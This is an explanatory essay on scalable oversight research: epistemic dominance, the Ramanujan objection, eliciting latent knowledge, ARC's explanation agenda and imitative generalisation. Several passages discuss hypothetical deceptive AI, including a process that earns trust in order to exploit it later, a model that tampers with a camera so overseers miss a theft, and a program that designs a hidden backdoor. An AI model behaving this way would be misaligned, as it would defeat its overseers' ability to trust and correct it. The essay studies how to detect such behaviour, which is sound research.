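*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman Go program to compare a player's chances of winning after each move with the chances after the program's choice. The professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and these moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

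A professional could have achieved some of this by memorising a program's openings, and the first person to copy a new opening would count as playing something novel. Scientific American reports that Shin and colleagues tested this and found that memorisation could not fully explain the better decisions and was unlikely to explain the increase in novelty.

These were real games that players wanted to win, unlike the chess puzzles. A program again rated the moves, but this one was much better at winning than the players. The evidence on causes is weaker because there was no comparable group of professionals without access to the new programs, and other changes in training could have contributed. Shin and colleagues therefore say only that AI may have prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

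The Go results suggest that people can learn more from a model over years than a short trial would reveal. They do not show how much of the programs' skill the professionals acquired, because average decision quality rises whether a player improves by copying particular moves, by understanding why they work, or just by feeling free to experiment.

### How much of a skill people have learned

In the chess study, AlphaZero scores 100% by definition, so the grandmasters closed about 29% of their gap with it by improving from 25% to 47%. The puzzles covered only 13 selected concepts, and the study did not test whether the players became stronger at chess in general.

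The retinal trainees closed about a third of the gap between chance and the best network's score of 0.97, though that network was tested on different patients. Ipek Oruc, the study's lead researcher, thinks the gap between 66% and 100% means there are more differences to discover, according to the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health, where Oruc works. The network's 0.97 is better evidence for this than the gap to 100%, because a photograph may not contain enough information to identify every patient's sex.

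The figure of a third of the distance also overstates how much of the evidence people can now use. By the square-root rule from the example of 1,600 weak cues, going from 0.66 to 0.97 would take about 20 times as many independent cues of the same quality. On that measure, people have learned to use about a twentieth of the evidence the best network detects.

This is too little for checking the network's predictions one by one. Suppose a trained doctor is right about 61% of single photographs, the best network is right about 91%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the network will be right about 86% of the time, so a doctor who overruled it would usually be wrong. The doctor's training is more useful for studying what the network relies on, since it suggests which parts of the eye to examine.

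Both studies also taught only what their methods could find. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that a few activations in one layer could represent, then kept those that another network learned easily. A skill that consists of weighing thousands of faint considerations would probably not appear among the candidates. Schut and colleagues did search late layers, where familiar ideas may be scarce. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) detected human concepts in another chess network with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones.

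Many of the rejected 98% of AlphaZero's candidate concepts were already familiar or too narrow to be worth teaching, so the high rejection rate does not mean that people could never learn them. But the 29% figure comes from concepts chosen partly because they were teachable, so it is probably too optimistic an estimate for AlphaZero's skill as a whole.

In the retinal study, the researchers formed hypotheses only about differences that they noticed in the altered pictures and knew how to measure. Earlier work had suggested that the macula, the central part of the retina, differs between the sexes, but the researchers saw no such pattern in the pictures and did not explore it. A fairer estimate of what people can learn would start from a random sample of a model's decisions, including those for which nobody has found a concept or a sign.

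## The argument over whether unlimited deliberation would be enough

The ophthalmologists and grandmasters had only brief lessons, but in principle a tree of assisted people can work on a question for as long as it requires. Short trials therefore can't settle whether amplification could match a learned skill. In 2019 Christiano tried to state exactly what matching one would involve. Researchers still disagree about whether any amount of deliberation could do it, and about how much the resources required would matter if it could.

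### When one reasoner dominates another

*Towards formalizing universality* compares an overseer, which answers questions in ordinary language, with a program that may not. An observer can ask the overseer what it believes, but has to interpret what the program does to work out its beliefs. Christiano allows several ways of doing this. One is to give a chess program a position, assume it is trying to win, and work out what it must believe for its move to make sense, perhaps that a pawn is worth three extra turns. Another is to look at what the output depends on. If a program returns 1 for 113,327, and would have returned 0 if that number had not been prime, then in a sense the program knows that 113,327 is prime.

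Christiano requires the overseer to be better informed than the program under every reasonable interpretation, rather than trying to pick the correct one. An interpretation is reasonable as long as it doesn't add difficult reasoning of its own. For example, someone who proves a theorem from the facts in a database can't say the database knew the theorem. Christiano admits that this is the least formal part of the definition.

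"Better informed" can't mean more accurate about everything. Suppose someone draws a king from a pack of cards, and a player learns only that it is a jack, queen or king. The player now knows more, but the player's estimate that the card is a queen has risen from 1 in 13 to 1 in 3, which is further from the truth. Christiano therefore introduces a judge, who compares the overseer with the program from outside. In the judge's view, the overseer epistemically dominates the program if this equation always holds:

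E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

- X is any quantity that stays within fixed limits, such as whether a patient is a man, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.
- E₁[X] is the overseer's estimate of X, and E₂[X] is the estimate that an interpreter ascribes to the program.
- Φ(E₁, E₂) is any simple piece of information about those two sets of beliefs, such as "the overseer's estimate is about 60% and the program's is about 90%".
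- E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] is the judge's own estimate of X after learning that information.
- E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)] is what the judge then expects the overseer's estimate to be.

Whatever the judge finds out about the two sets of beliefs, in other words, the judge ends up going by the overseer.

For example, suppose the program is a network that predicts a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, and the overseer knows only the few signs that people can name. The judge initially thinks the patient is equally likely to be a man or a woman. The overseer gives a 60% chance that the patient is a man, and the network gives 90%. If the two rely on independent evidence, the judge should multiply their odds, 1.5 to 1 and 9 to 1, to get 13.5 to 1, or 93%. The left side of the equation is then 93% and the right side is 60%, so the overseer does not dominate the network. To dominate it, the overseer would have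 to find out what the network had detected and reach 93% itself. Hearing the network's 90% would then not change the judge's mind.

An overseer is universal if it dominates every program up to a given size. Bigger programs need bigger overseers, but Christiano hopes the overseer's budget need only be a fixed multiple of the program's. The overseer may also use the program as a hint. For example, debaters could train alongside a network, read its weights and activations throughout, and refer to individual examples in its training data. Christiano doubts that any of the practical designs in the essay would be universal without further ideas, and focuses on whether idealised versions would be.

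Because the definition depends on the judge, dominance is not a guarantee. Suppose a program proposes a design for a computer with a hidden backdoor. A judge who thinks the overseer dominates the program will expect the overseer to know about the backdoor if it would work. The program could still succeed by luck if it relies on an assumption that the overseer considers silly but that turns out to be true.

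The overseer must also know everything the judge knows. If Bob knows something that Alice doesn't, a debate refereed by Alice can't be universal from Bob's perspective. This is a problem for Christiano's own plans, which would show each person only a limited range of simple inputs, because complicated ones might lead people to behave badly. People use some of their knowledge, such as how to take in a whole photograph, only on large inputs, so the restriction would remove that knowledge from the tree.

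### Deduction, simulation and alien reasoning

Christiano then looks for programs that would be hard to dominate. Most of the examples work like ordinary training, in that they search through many candidate programs, keep one that correctly answers a large set of past questions, and apply it to new ones.

The easiest case is the one described earlier, in which the winning candidate makes short deductions from a few axioms and the overseer tests those axioms against the past data. One of Christiano's axioms for a poker-playing program is that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. The overseer can test it with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a claim against its rival by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if the rival is. Suppose the claim is that Bob twitches on 60% of bluffs, the rival claim is that he twitches on 30%, and the overseer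 starts by giving the first claim 1 chance in 1,000. If Bob twitched on 36 of 60 past bluffs, the odds rise by a factor of about 100,000 and the overseer becomes 99% sure, whereas no amount of deliberation without that record would have moved it from 1 in 1,000.

The winning candidate might instead simulate the situation. Past data can again show that the simulation is accurate, but the overseer may not understand what it contains. Suppose it tracks every atom in a room where Alice and Bob are talking. Its internal state is only a list of atoms, but an interpreter might reasonably ascribe to it detailed beliefs about Alice and Bob. To match those beliefs, the overseer needs a bridging hypothesis, a rule that connects arrangements of atoms with people and what they are doing. The overseer can test such a rule by checking whether it explains other facts about the scene. Christiano hopes that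 finding the rule is not much harder than finding the simulation, because a simulation that explains how people behave must already contain part of the connection.

Christiano's most elaborate example is a program that makes forecasts in a way no person would. It predicts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large table. Each row and column stands for an unlabelled proposition, and each entry is roughly the probability that its row's and column's propositions are both true. The entries must obey ordinary logic. For instance, if one proposition is certain, the probability that it and another are both true must equal the probability of the other alone. From all the tables that meet these constraints, the program picks the one with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from all the entries. It then reports that table's entry for "the market will rise".

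An overseer with the past data can easily learn that this method forecasts well. It is much harder to learn what the other rows mean and whether to trust them. Christiano has an argument that such a table should tend to contain accurate beliefs, but he doesn't think an overseer can count on finding similar arguments. Such arguments may be much longer than the method itself and harder to find, and some good methods may have none. Instead, the overseer would search for labels for the rows. The right labels would explain both why the limits on the table resemble ordinary logic and why the forecasts succeed, so they should be more believable than an account that treats these as two coincidences.

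A program may also design another program and rely on it after very little testing, as human programmers do, so there is no long record of past successes to learn from. Christiano suggests that the overseer should first dominate the designer. The overseer would then know why the designer expected the new program to work.

These sketches suggest that universality is possible but don't prove it, and Christiano calls the discussion speculative. They assume an overseer that can apply Bayes' rule to an enormous range of hypotheses, which no tree of people has done. But the pneumonia X-rays show what an overseer would gain from universality beyond access to the data. With the data alone, it would have made the same mistake as the network. If it also dominated the network, it would have known that the network was identifying which hospital each image came from, and could have discounted that clue.

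### Ramanujan's intuitions

Alex Zhu challenged the idea with a human example in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019). The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan recorded nearly 3,900 results, many with no apparent derivation, and mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them. In one story, a friend asked him to find *n* and *x* for a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500 and the house numbers to the left of house *x* have the same sum as those to its right. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He explained that when he heard the problem, he knew the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

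The puzzle is to find whole numbers with *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2, where *n* is the number of houses on the street. If *n* is 288 and *x* is 204, both sides equal 41,616. Anyone can check that in a minute, and a patient clerk could find it by trying every street length from 50 to 500. But this search would not teach the clerk to recognise, on hearing a new problem, that a continued fraction will solve it.

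Zhu accepts that explicit, step-by-step reasoning can verify Ramanujan's results, but doubts that it could reproduce the intuitions behind them, since no later mathematician seems to have worked as he did. If HCH is universal, it must dominate an AI theorem prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. Zhu takes this to mean that HCH must be able to reproduce the prover's intuitions, but allows that this reading of universality may be mistaken.

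The lack of a second Ramanujan is weak evidence about HCH, because no mathematician could look inside Ramanujan's head, while an overseer could inspect a theorem prover's weights. Commenting on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Wei Dai guessed that HCH would reverse engineer the theorem prover, work out why it succeeds, and then reason the same way. Dai saw no reason to expect this to be quick. The overseer might first need a good theory of logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

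The work needed to understand a program could therefore grow much faster than the program does. If understanding a program of *n* steps takes 10*n* steps, understanding a billion-step program takes ten billion, which fits Christiano's hope of a fixed multiple. If it takes *n*² steps, understanding the same program takes a billion billion. Dai thought that even a polynomial such as *n*² might be too optimistic.

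An overseer could avoid this problem by rejecting any program it can't understand within a fixed multiple of the program's budget. That might be safe, but it would give up the skills that make the program valuable. Dai also pointed out that an overseer who understood everything a network was doing during training would in effect be programming it by hand, one small change at a time. If so, amplification might have the same weaknesses as handwritten programs, which lost to learned ones at chess and protein prediction.

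### Trusting an intuition because it works

Christiano replied to the Ramanujan objection that a universal reasoner doesn't have to reproduce every intuition and may use one simply "because it works". If a theorem prover's hunches have been correct 1,000 times, an overseer can conclude that they are usually correct, as it would with any other reliable regularity. Someone in an amplification tree can ask about the prover's record as an ordinary subquestion. The overseer has to do more only when the intuition also implies facts that nobody can check against that record.

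This reply considerably weakens Zhu's objection. Laboratories can compare AlphaFold's predictions with measured structures, and anyone can check whether a chess program wins its games. For skills like these, an overseer who knows a system's track record can rely on its answers without being able to derive them.

The reply fails when two explanations predict the same record. Suppose the prover's hunches are either true in general or true only in the cases people can check. Both hypotheses predict a perfect record, so the record can't change the odds between them. An overseer that initially thinks the first is 100 times as likely as the second will still think so after a million successes. It has to rely on its initial judgement that the simpler claim is more plausible, which Christiano regards as a legitimate argument. But the simpler claim can be wrong. The held-out tests in the pneumonia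 study fitted both "the network finds pneumonia" and "the network partly identifies the hospital", and the second was true.

Christiano considers the problem hard when the process makes true statements to earn trust it intends to exploit later. Until then, its record would look exactly like an honest one. To dominate such a process, an overseer would have to know what was going on inside it, which brings back the work of reverse engineering that Dai described. The overseer can skip that work for a harmless heuristic, but it can't tell from the record alone which heuristics are harmless.

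Christiano has suggested one reason for hope. A process that plans to exploit people's trust must contain some structure that does the planning, so an overseer at least has something to find. Some other heuristics have no internal structure to understand. For example, if someone hides a random circuit of 20 logic gates in a box, people can discover what it does only by guessing and checking.

### Gradient descent against science

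In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu shifted the argument from whether deliberation could be enough to how many resources it would take. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A network predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI chooses actions that lead to a video people like. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. If the network correctly predicts the misleading video, its activations presumably contain information about the tampering. The researchers therefore want to train a reporter, an addition to the network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

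People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two different reporters would do equally well on those. One translates the network's internal representation into human terms, while the other predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video and so fails when the tampering is too clever for people to notice. To tell them apart, people need training cases in which they understand more than an ordinary viewer would. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider giving people AI assistants, trained through amplification or debate, that would speed up science until people understood everything the network had learned.

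Their objection is that gradient descent may be more efficient than science. People learn through arguments, observations and experiments, which may take more effort than adjusting weights to yield the same knowledge. For example, the network might learn a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. If assisted science needed far more computation to discover that fact, a project with a budget similar to the network's would not find it. The bad reporter would then answer every training question correctly but fail to report an attack that used the fact.

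They illustrate this with the earlier comparison between a model that explains protein folding and a stronger AlphaFold. They also imagine a future in which the best way to study biology is to train large networks, and people know nothing about those networks except that their predictions are good.

The history of protein prediction supports part of this, since decades of work on handwritten methods did not match what AlphaFold learned from data. But those methods were meant to predict structures, and nobody has measured how much work it would take to explain one. Christiano, Cotra and Xu concede that someone might still show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. They claim only that people may be unable to do so within the relevant budget. Their standard is also strict, since they want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training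 the network without supervision.

#### A cost, or an impossibility

Critics have replied that the argument shows that supervision would be expensive, not that it would be impossible. The owner of a diamond is not competing with anyone, and might gladly pay five times as much for a vault whose reporter had enough computation to keep up with its predictor. The owner could also avoid the opaque planner and let AI systems debate each proposed action.

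The critics are right that the argument gives no reason to think amplification would fail with unlimited money and time. Their reply is persuasive if amplification costs five times as much as an unsupervised system, since many buyers of protein predictions or medical diagnoses would pay that much for a system they could oversee. It is less persuasive for a company whose rivals can release an unsupervised system first, and it fails if Dai is right that the cost could grow faster than any polynomial. Nobody has estimated the extra cost for any real skill.

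A tree of people with unlimited time could match a network's answers if it had the training data, because it could carry out the training itself. Gradient descent consists of arithmetic, and people can do arithmetic without understanding what it is for, as in the example of 1,600 weak cues. A training run of 10²¹ multiplications, which is modest by today's standards, would take one person about 300 trillion years at ten seconds each. The tree would end up with the same weights as the network and understand them no better than the network's designers do. Reproducing the answers this way does not show that unlimited deliberation is enough to understand them, or to detect a process that behaves well only until it has an opportunity to do otherwise.

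### What data add to an algorithm

Part of the gap between deliberation and training comes from data, and for some problems theorists can prove how much difference data make. In *Power of data in quantum machine learning*, Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2020) studied a function *f*(*x*) whose input *x* is a list of *p* numbers that sets a quantum system's starting state. The function's value is the average result of measuring the system after it evolves. They proved that if an ordinary computer could efficiently calculate *f*(*x*) for every such system without training data, then ordinary computers could efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can. Most experts think ordinary computers can't do that.

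An ordinary computer can learn to predict *f*(*x*) from data because the function has a simple form, a sum of terms *B*ₖₗ*x*ₖ*x*ₗ, one for each pair of input numbers. The coefficients *B*ₖₗ may be extremely hard to calculate from the physics, but they are the same for every input, so the computer can infer them from measurements.

In an invented example with two input numbers, the function has the form *ax*₁² + *bx*₁*x*₂ + *cx*₂². If the input (1, 0) gives 0.2, then *a* is 0.2. If (0, 1) gives −0.4, then *c* is −0.4. If (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.056, then *b* must be 0.5. The learner can then predict that (0.8, 0.6) will give 0.224 without knowing anything about quantum mechanics.

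In general, Huang and colleagues show that *N* examples bring the average error down to at most a constant times √(*p*²/*N*). To reach an error of ε, the learner needs a number of examples proportional to *p*²/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many examples. They note that this simple case requires about as much data as the model has dimensions, and that problems are more interesting when a learner can manage with much less.

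#### One example that settles everything

They also constructed a problem that a single example makes solvable. A simplified version starts with an easy question, such as whether a number is even. For each length of number, either all the answers are correct or all of them are reversed, depending on a hidden bit that no algorithm can compute. Without data, even unlimited computing time would not reveal whether "yes" means even or odd for seven-digit numbers. With one labelled seven-digit number, anyone can work this out and answer for all the others.

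Huang and colleagues point out that nobody could obtain labels like these in practice, because no real process can compute them. But the world is quantum mechanical, so measurements of it can contain answers that an ordinary computer could not efficiently calculate. If an ordinary computer could efficiently simulate the whole universe, such measurements would give no advantage. On this view, data are valuable partly because the physical processes that produced them have already carried out the computation.

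Later work extended the result to more realistic physics. In *Provably efficient machine learning for quantum many-body problems*, Huang, Kueng and colleagues (2021) proved that, for a broad class of materials, an ordinary learning algorithm can efficiently predict the properties of a material in its lowest-energy state after training on measurements of other materials in the same phase. Under widely accepted assumptions, no ordinary algorithm without data can give the same guarantee. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (2026) lists several more results of this kind.

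Theorists compare examples with advice, a hint of reasonable length chosen perfectly for all problems of a given size. Huang and colleagues showed that advice is at least as useful as examples, and *On classical advice, sampling advice and complexity assumptions for learning separations* (2024) proved that it is strictly more useful. With the right hint, an algorithm can solve some problems that it cannot solve with examples picked by another efficient algorithm.

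These theorems apply to people as well as networks. A tree of people that receives the examples can solve for the coefficients just as a computer does. Without the examples, the tree would need an enormous number of members to solve the quantum problems, and no number would be enough for the problem with hidden bits. This supports Christiano's insistence that the overseer should see the training data. Predicting protein structures seems similar, though nobody has proved that it belongs to either class. A protein in a cell folds without anyone calculating the forces on its atoms, and AlphaFold learned from 100,000 records of the result.

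### Whether explaining a skill costs more than finding it

An overseer with the data and the finished network does not have to repeat the search that produced it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* compares this to aliens giving people the code of the simulation they live in and a computer to run it. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the simulation's rules through science, but by watching the program run, they might learn in a few years which parts of it correspond to tables and people. Christiano, Cotra and Xu were not satisfied with this hope, because they could not describe how people would recognise the right correspondence.

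The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the organisation behind that work, has since looked for a way to automate the search. ARC conjectured in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (December 2022) that finding an explanation of what a model does takes no more computation than finding and running the model. The explanation need not make sense to people. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, it might contain up to 175 billion numbers of its own. No person could read that, but a computer might find it by a search that runs alongside the training.

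Explanations can be longer than the thing they explain. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining a regularity in the result may require describing a pattern of 250 cells. ARC responds that such a pattern matters only if it often arises by chance during the simulation. A search that uses as much computation as the simulation should therefore also find it. In 2022 ARC had neither a strong argument that its approach would work in the worst case nor a compelling counterexample.

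Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, divides the question into two bets in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians working by hand have found thousands of surprising patterns and reliably explained them, so perhaps gradient descent can also be used to explain what it has found. Christiano puts the chance of that at less than 50-50. That is a low estimate from the person who proposed amplification, especially since people might never be able to read the explanations.

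In the worst case, it may also be impossible to understand a network from its finished weights alone. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from 2026, accepts that ordinary analysis would fail on a network scrambled in this way. ARC therefore plans to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it appears in the weights. Ordinary training isn't designed to scramble networks, and the readable neurons in language models suggest that it leaves a good deal of structure visible.

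However, someone can know how a network came about without understanding it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) notes in its essay that a short program and a random seed would in principle reproduce every weight in AlphaZero. That description is complete, but it wouldn't tell a chess player why AlphaZero made a particular move. ARC suggests adding longer descriptions that take less time to run, and says it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

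The essay also gives a reason to trust a record of successes in some cases but not others. Only measurement can show how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice, and samples are a safe way to learn such facts because nature is not adapted to fool people. Training, by contrast, has adjusted a model's weights to produce behavior that looks good to people. An overseer can therefore learn about the world from data, but needs to know how the model works before trusting it in new cases.

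Even a successful search for explanations might miss a model's hidden plan to earn trust and later exploit it. A discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the concern that the search would focus on whatever explains the model's performance in training, to which such a plan contributes nothing. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the organisation now has much clearer answers to most such questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

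## Imitative generalisation: searching for knowledge people can use

People may be unable to read the explanations that ARC hopes to find automatically. In 2020 Christiano had proposed a different search, limited to knowledge that people can use. He called the idea "learning the prior", and Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, calls a simplified version "imitative generalisation". The aim is to give an overseer everything a network could have learned from a large dataset, without anyone having to study all of it.

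### Which rule a network prefers

A prior is what a reasoner expects before seeing any data. Networks have something similar, because their design and training make some patterns easier to fit than others. When several rules explain the training data equally well, this bias determines which one the network applies to new cases. Christiano worries that it may favour rules that people would reject.

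*Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) explains why this could be dangerous. A network may learn to give whatever answer would look best to people, because that may be simpler than being right about things they cannot check. It may also learn to predict well only while doing so serves some hidden goal.

Barnes gives a more ordinary example, in which workers have to sort photographs of dogs by breed. They know what dogs are but not what the breeds look like, and they have only a set of labelled photographs in which every husky is standing on snow. A network trained on these photographs may learn to label as a husky any picture with many white pixels in its lower half, and then fail on a husky standing on grass. The workers would find that rule absurd, even though it fits every photograph they have.

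Debate also needs a way to use knowledge that comes from experience. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes imagines two debaters who disagree about whether to solve a physics problem by considering energy or forces. Each relies on what worked on earlier problems rather than on a logical argument. Going back through the training data to settle every such dispute would be impractically slow. Imitative generalisation would go through the data once and produce something that both debaters could cite.

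### The algorithm

Let Z be a set of instructions or background facts, such as a guide to dog breeds. The method has four steps:

1. Ask people how plausible they find different versions of Z, without considering the labelled cases. Few people could put a number on this, so in practice they say which of two versions is more plausible. Train a model to predict their judgments.
2. Show people one case and one version of Z at a time, and ask how likely each label would be if Z were true. Train a model to predict these answers too.
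3. Search for the version of Z with the highest value of log P(Z) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, Z). Here P(Z) is the plausibility from step 1, and P(*y* | *x*, Z) is the probability from step 2 of the known label *y* for case *x*. The sum covers every labelled case. As the search reaches new versions of Z, collect more human judgments about them and retrain both models.
4. Give the winning Z to people, who use it to label a random sample of the new cases. Train a model to imitate them and let it label the rest.

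Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so step 3 applies Bayes' rule. It selects the version of Z that people would consider most probable if they could consider all the data, but nobody has to consider more than one case at a time. Networks still make most of the judgments, but they imitate people only on the kinds of cases that people have answered. Generalising from the old photographs to the new ones depends on human judgment, and people can check any of the final labels by applying Z themselves.

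### The huskies in numbers

Suppose there are 200 labelled photographs, and that people following either rule give the correct label of each one a probability of 90%. Before looking at the labels, they think the rule about wolf-like dogs has 1 chance in 1,000 of being right, and the rule about white pixels 1 in 1,000,000. In natural logarithms, the invented scores are:

| Instructions | Log prior | Log likelihood of the labels | Total |
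|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | −6.9 | −21.1 | −28.0 |
| A husky is a picture with a lot of white in its lower half | −13.8 | −21.1 | −34.9 |

Both rules fit the labels equally well, so the choice depends on the prior, which favours the first rule by odds of 1,000 to 1 (a difference of 6.9 in natural log probability). People who follow the first rule will recognise a husky on grass.

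The prior matters much less when one rule fits the labels better than the other. Snow is easier to spot than a resemblance to a wolf, so people using the snow rule might assign each correct label a probability of 95%. The snow rule's total then rises to −24.1, which is the higher of the two. The prior counts only once, while every photograph adds to the fit term, so at these rates the snow rule has the higher total for any collection of more than about 128 photographs.

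A better version of Z can avoid this by explaining the snow. Suppose it says that huskies look like wolves, and that whoever made this collection happened to photograph them all on snow. If people think this has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being true, and it helps them assign 95% probability to each correct label, it scores −21.8 and beats both simpler rules. People who read it would also know not to rely on snow elsewhere. Similarly, in the pneumonia data, the statement "Mount Sinai's X-rays more often show pneumonia" could explain why the metal token predicts pneumonia, and people who read it would know not to use the token in Indiana. The search would favour such a statement because it improves the score.

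Choosing a single winner can also discard plausible rules. If two rules' scores differ by one point, the odds are only 2.7 to 1, and a careful person would keep both in mind. Barnes and Christiano intend Z itself to express this uncertainty, but *Notes on Learning the Prior* questions whether the published descriptions yield anything more than the single most probable Z.

### Instructions that words can't carry

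Barnes told AXRP that the researchers had no version that seemed likely to work. One problem is how to search through texts. Ordinary training uses calculus to work out how to adjust every weight to improve the score slightly, but there is no such calculation for choosing which sentence to change in a guidebook. Barnes suggests having people demonstrate how they would improve a draft, then training a model to imitate them.

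Barnes is unsure whether words can convey some kinds of knowledge, which is a harder problem. Barnes expects that explaining how to recognise even a dog breed is significantly harder than showing someone examples, and suggests adding diagrams. Barnes also thinks that searching for a text containing everything AlphaFold has learned about protein folding would be horribly inefficient, and that people would have no idea what the text meant.

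The search might also find a useless shortcut, the instruction "copy the output of this big neural network". This would fit the data extremely well, but people would again have to trust a network they do not understand. Barnes wants the human prior to count against this instruction, and hopes that if a network contains any structure people could use, a version of Z that explains that structure would score higher than the instruction to copy.

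The prior can't do this alone if the readable version is much less accurate. For example, the doctor trained to read a patient's sex from the retina is right about 61% of the time, and the best network is right about 91% of the time. If each one's confidence always matches its accuracy, the network gains an average of about 0.37 in log likelihood over the doctor per photograph. Even if people initially thought "copy the network" was a million times less plausible than the doctor's list of signs, it would overtake the list after about 38 photographs. Imitative generalisation therefore needs readable knowledge that captures nearly all of the skill.

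### Networks with notes

Z could also be a network with notes on what its parts do. In Barnes's example, one note is that neuron 327 indicates dog ears. People who accept the notes can run the network and judge a photograph by which parts respond, without knowing how each part works. Barnes compares this to helping a blind person label photographs. Written instructions would have to explain how to find edges pixel by pixel, but with labelled detectors for ears, tails and fur, the person could reason about the dog. The search is also easier because it can start from a network already trained on the photographs in the usual way.

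But the notes may be false. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* points out that someone could label the snow detector "husky" and the network would do just as well on the training photographs. Barnes relies on the human prior to catch this mislabelling. If people can see that the "husky" neuron responds to snow and not to ears, tail or fur, they should find the notes implausible.

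The training data can expose some other mistakes. If a part that detects boats is described in the notes as "pointy ears", people who rely on that description will mislabel dogs. But people who copy the network's final answer don't use the notes, so their accuracy is no evidence that the notes are true. A better test would make people depend on the notes. Tigges and colleagues did something similar by replacing neurons' outputs with values guessed from written descriptions.

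#### Microscope AI

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, has proposed using a trained network only as a source of insight, an approach known as microscope AI. Researchers would train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge to do the task themselves. They would not have to deploy a system that might act on its own goals, and they could inspect each idea before relying on it. Barnes reports that the team behind OpenAI Microscope, a collection of visualisations of the neurons in vision networks, learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart. The chess and retinal lessons were also small examples of the approach.

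Microscope AI trains a network first and interprets it afterwards, whereas imitative generalisation searches directly for a Z that people can interpret. However, *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Christiano saying, about a year after the original proposal, that Z would probably have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network. It also quotes Irving's view that Z would likely end up being the network's weights. In that case, the *Notes* suggest, imitative generalisation may become a version of microscope AI. People would then have to understand the network that the proposal was meant to replace with something readable.

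### When the best model has no diamonds

*Eliciting latent knowledge* assumes, for the sake of argument, that researchers can overcome these technical difficulties. Christiano, Cotra and Xu turned to imitative generalisation because science might be less efficient than gradient descent. They represent a person's understanding of the diamond's vault as a Bayes net, a diagram whose nodes are facts or events and whose arrows show which nodes depend on which. Imitative generalisation searches for the changes to this diagram that would let people best predict the security video.

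The hope is that the best diagram would add new facts about, say, transistors and keep familiar nodes such as "diamond" and "robber". In the worst case, it drops those nodes. People could then use it to predict the video but would still have no way to tell whether the diamond was in the vault. This is an ontology mismatch, meaning that the model's internal categories do not correspond to the concepts people use.

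Some mismatches are easy to bridge. If a model records what is at every point in space, a program can go through the points, find the diamond, and report whether it is in the vault or in a robber's bag. It would be harder to translate a model that forecast events from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believed. Christiano, Cotra and Xu worry most about messy mismatches, in which people would not recognise the model's categories as abstractions. Language models contain readable neurons, which is some reason to worry less than in 2021, at least about models that learn from human writing.

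Training a reporter to translate the model's categories into human ones may not work either. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (Christiano, 2021) raises the concern that the simplest way to translate may be to work out what a person would conclude from the video, as the bad reporter does.

#### Attempts to rule out the wrong translation

*Eliciting latent knowledge* considers penalising the wrong translation for being complicated. A model needs only a rule for finding diamonds in its own categories to report on the diamond honestly, whereas it needs a whole model of human reasoning to predict what a person would conclude. But the honest rule could get longer as the model's categories move further from human ones, from solid objects to molecules, then atoms, then fields. The model of human reasoning would stay the same size, so it could eventually be simpler than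 the honest rule.

Another idea is to reward answers that depend only on early parts of the network's calculation. An honest reporter could answer as soon as the network had computed that the robber would take the diamond, while a reporter that predicts human opinion would have to wait until the network had computed what the video would show. Christiano, Cotra and Xu found a counterexample to this too, in which a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and only later decides whether to steal it. The network could then compute what people will believe before it computes what will happen. A reporter rewarded for answering early might learn to stop there and say that the diamond is safe.

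They did not treat these failures as proof that no method could work. They were unsure whether ontology mismatch made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

### Judging a library

Z may have to be very large. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Christiano's suggestion that it might be "a full library of books", with AI debaters finding the passages that matter for each case. That could work for labelling, because someone looking at a fluffy dog needs only the pages on similar dogs. But step 1 requires judging how plausible Z is as a whole, and nobody can take in a library at once.

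The most direct measure of plausibility is the probability that every statement in Z is true. Suppose Z contains 1,000 statements, each 99% likely. If they are independent, the chance that all are true is about 1 in 23,000. If they are either all true or all false, it is 99%. The log prior could be anywhere from about −10 to −0.01, a wider range than the gap of 6.9 that decided between the two rules for huskies. People can't say which of two libraries is more plausible without knowing how the statements depend on each other.

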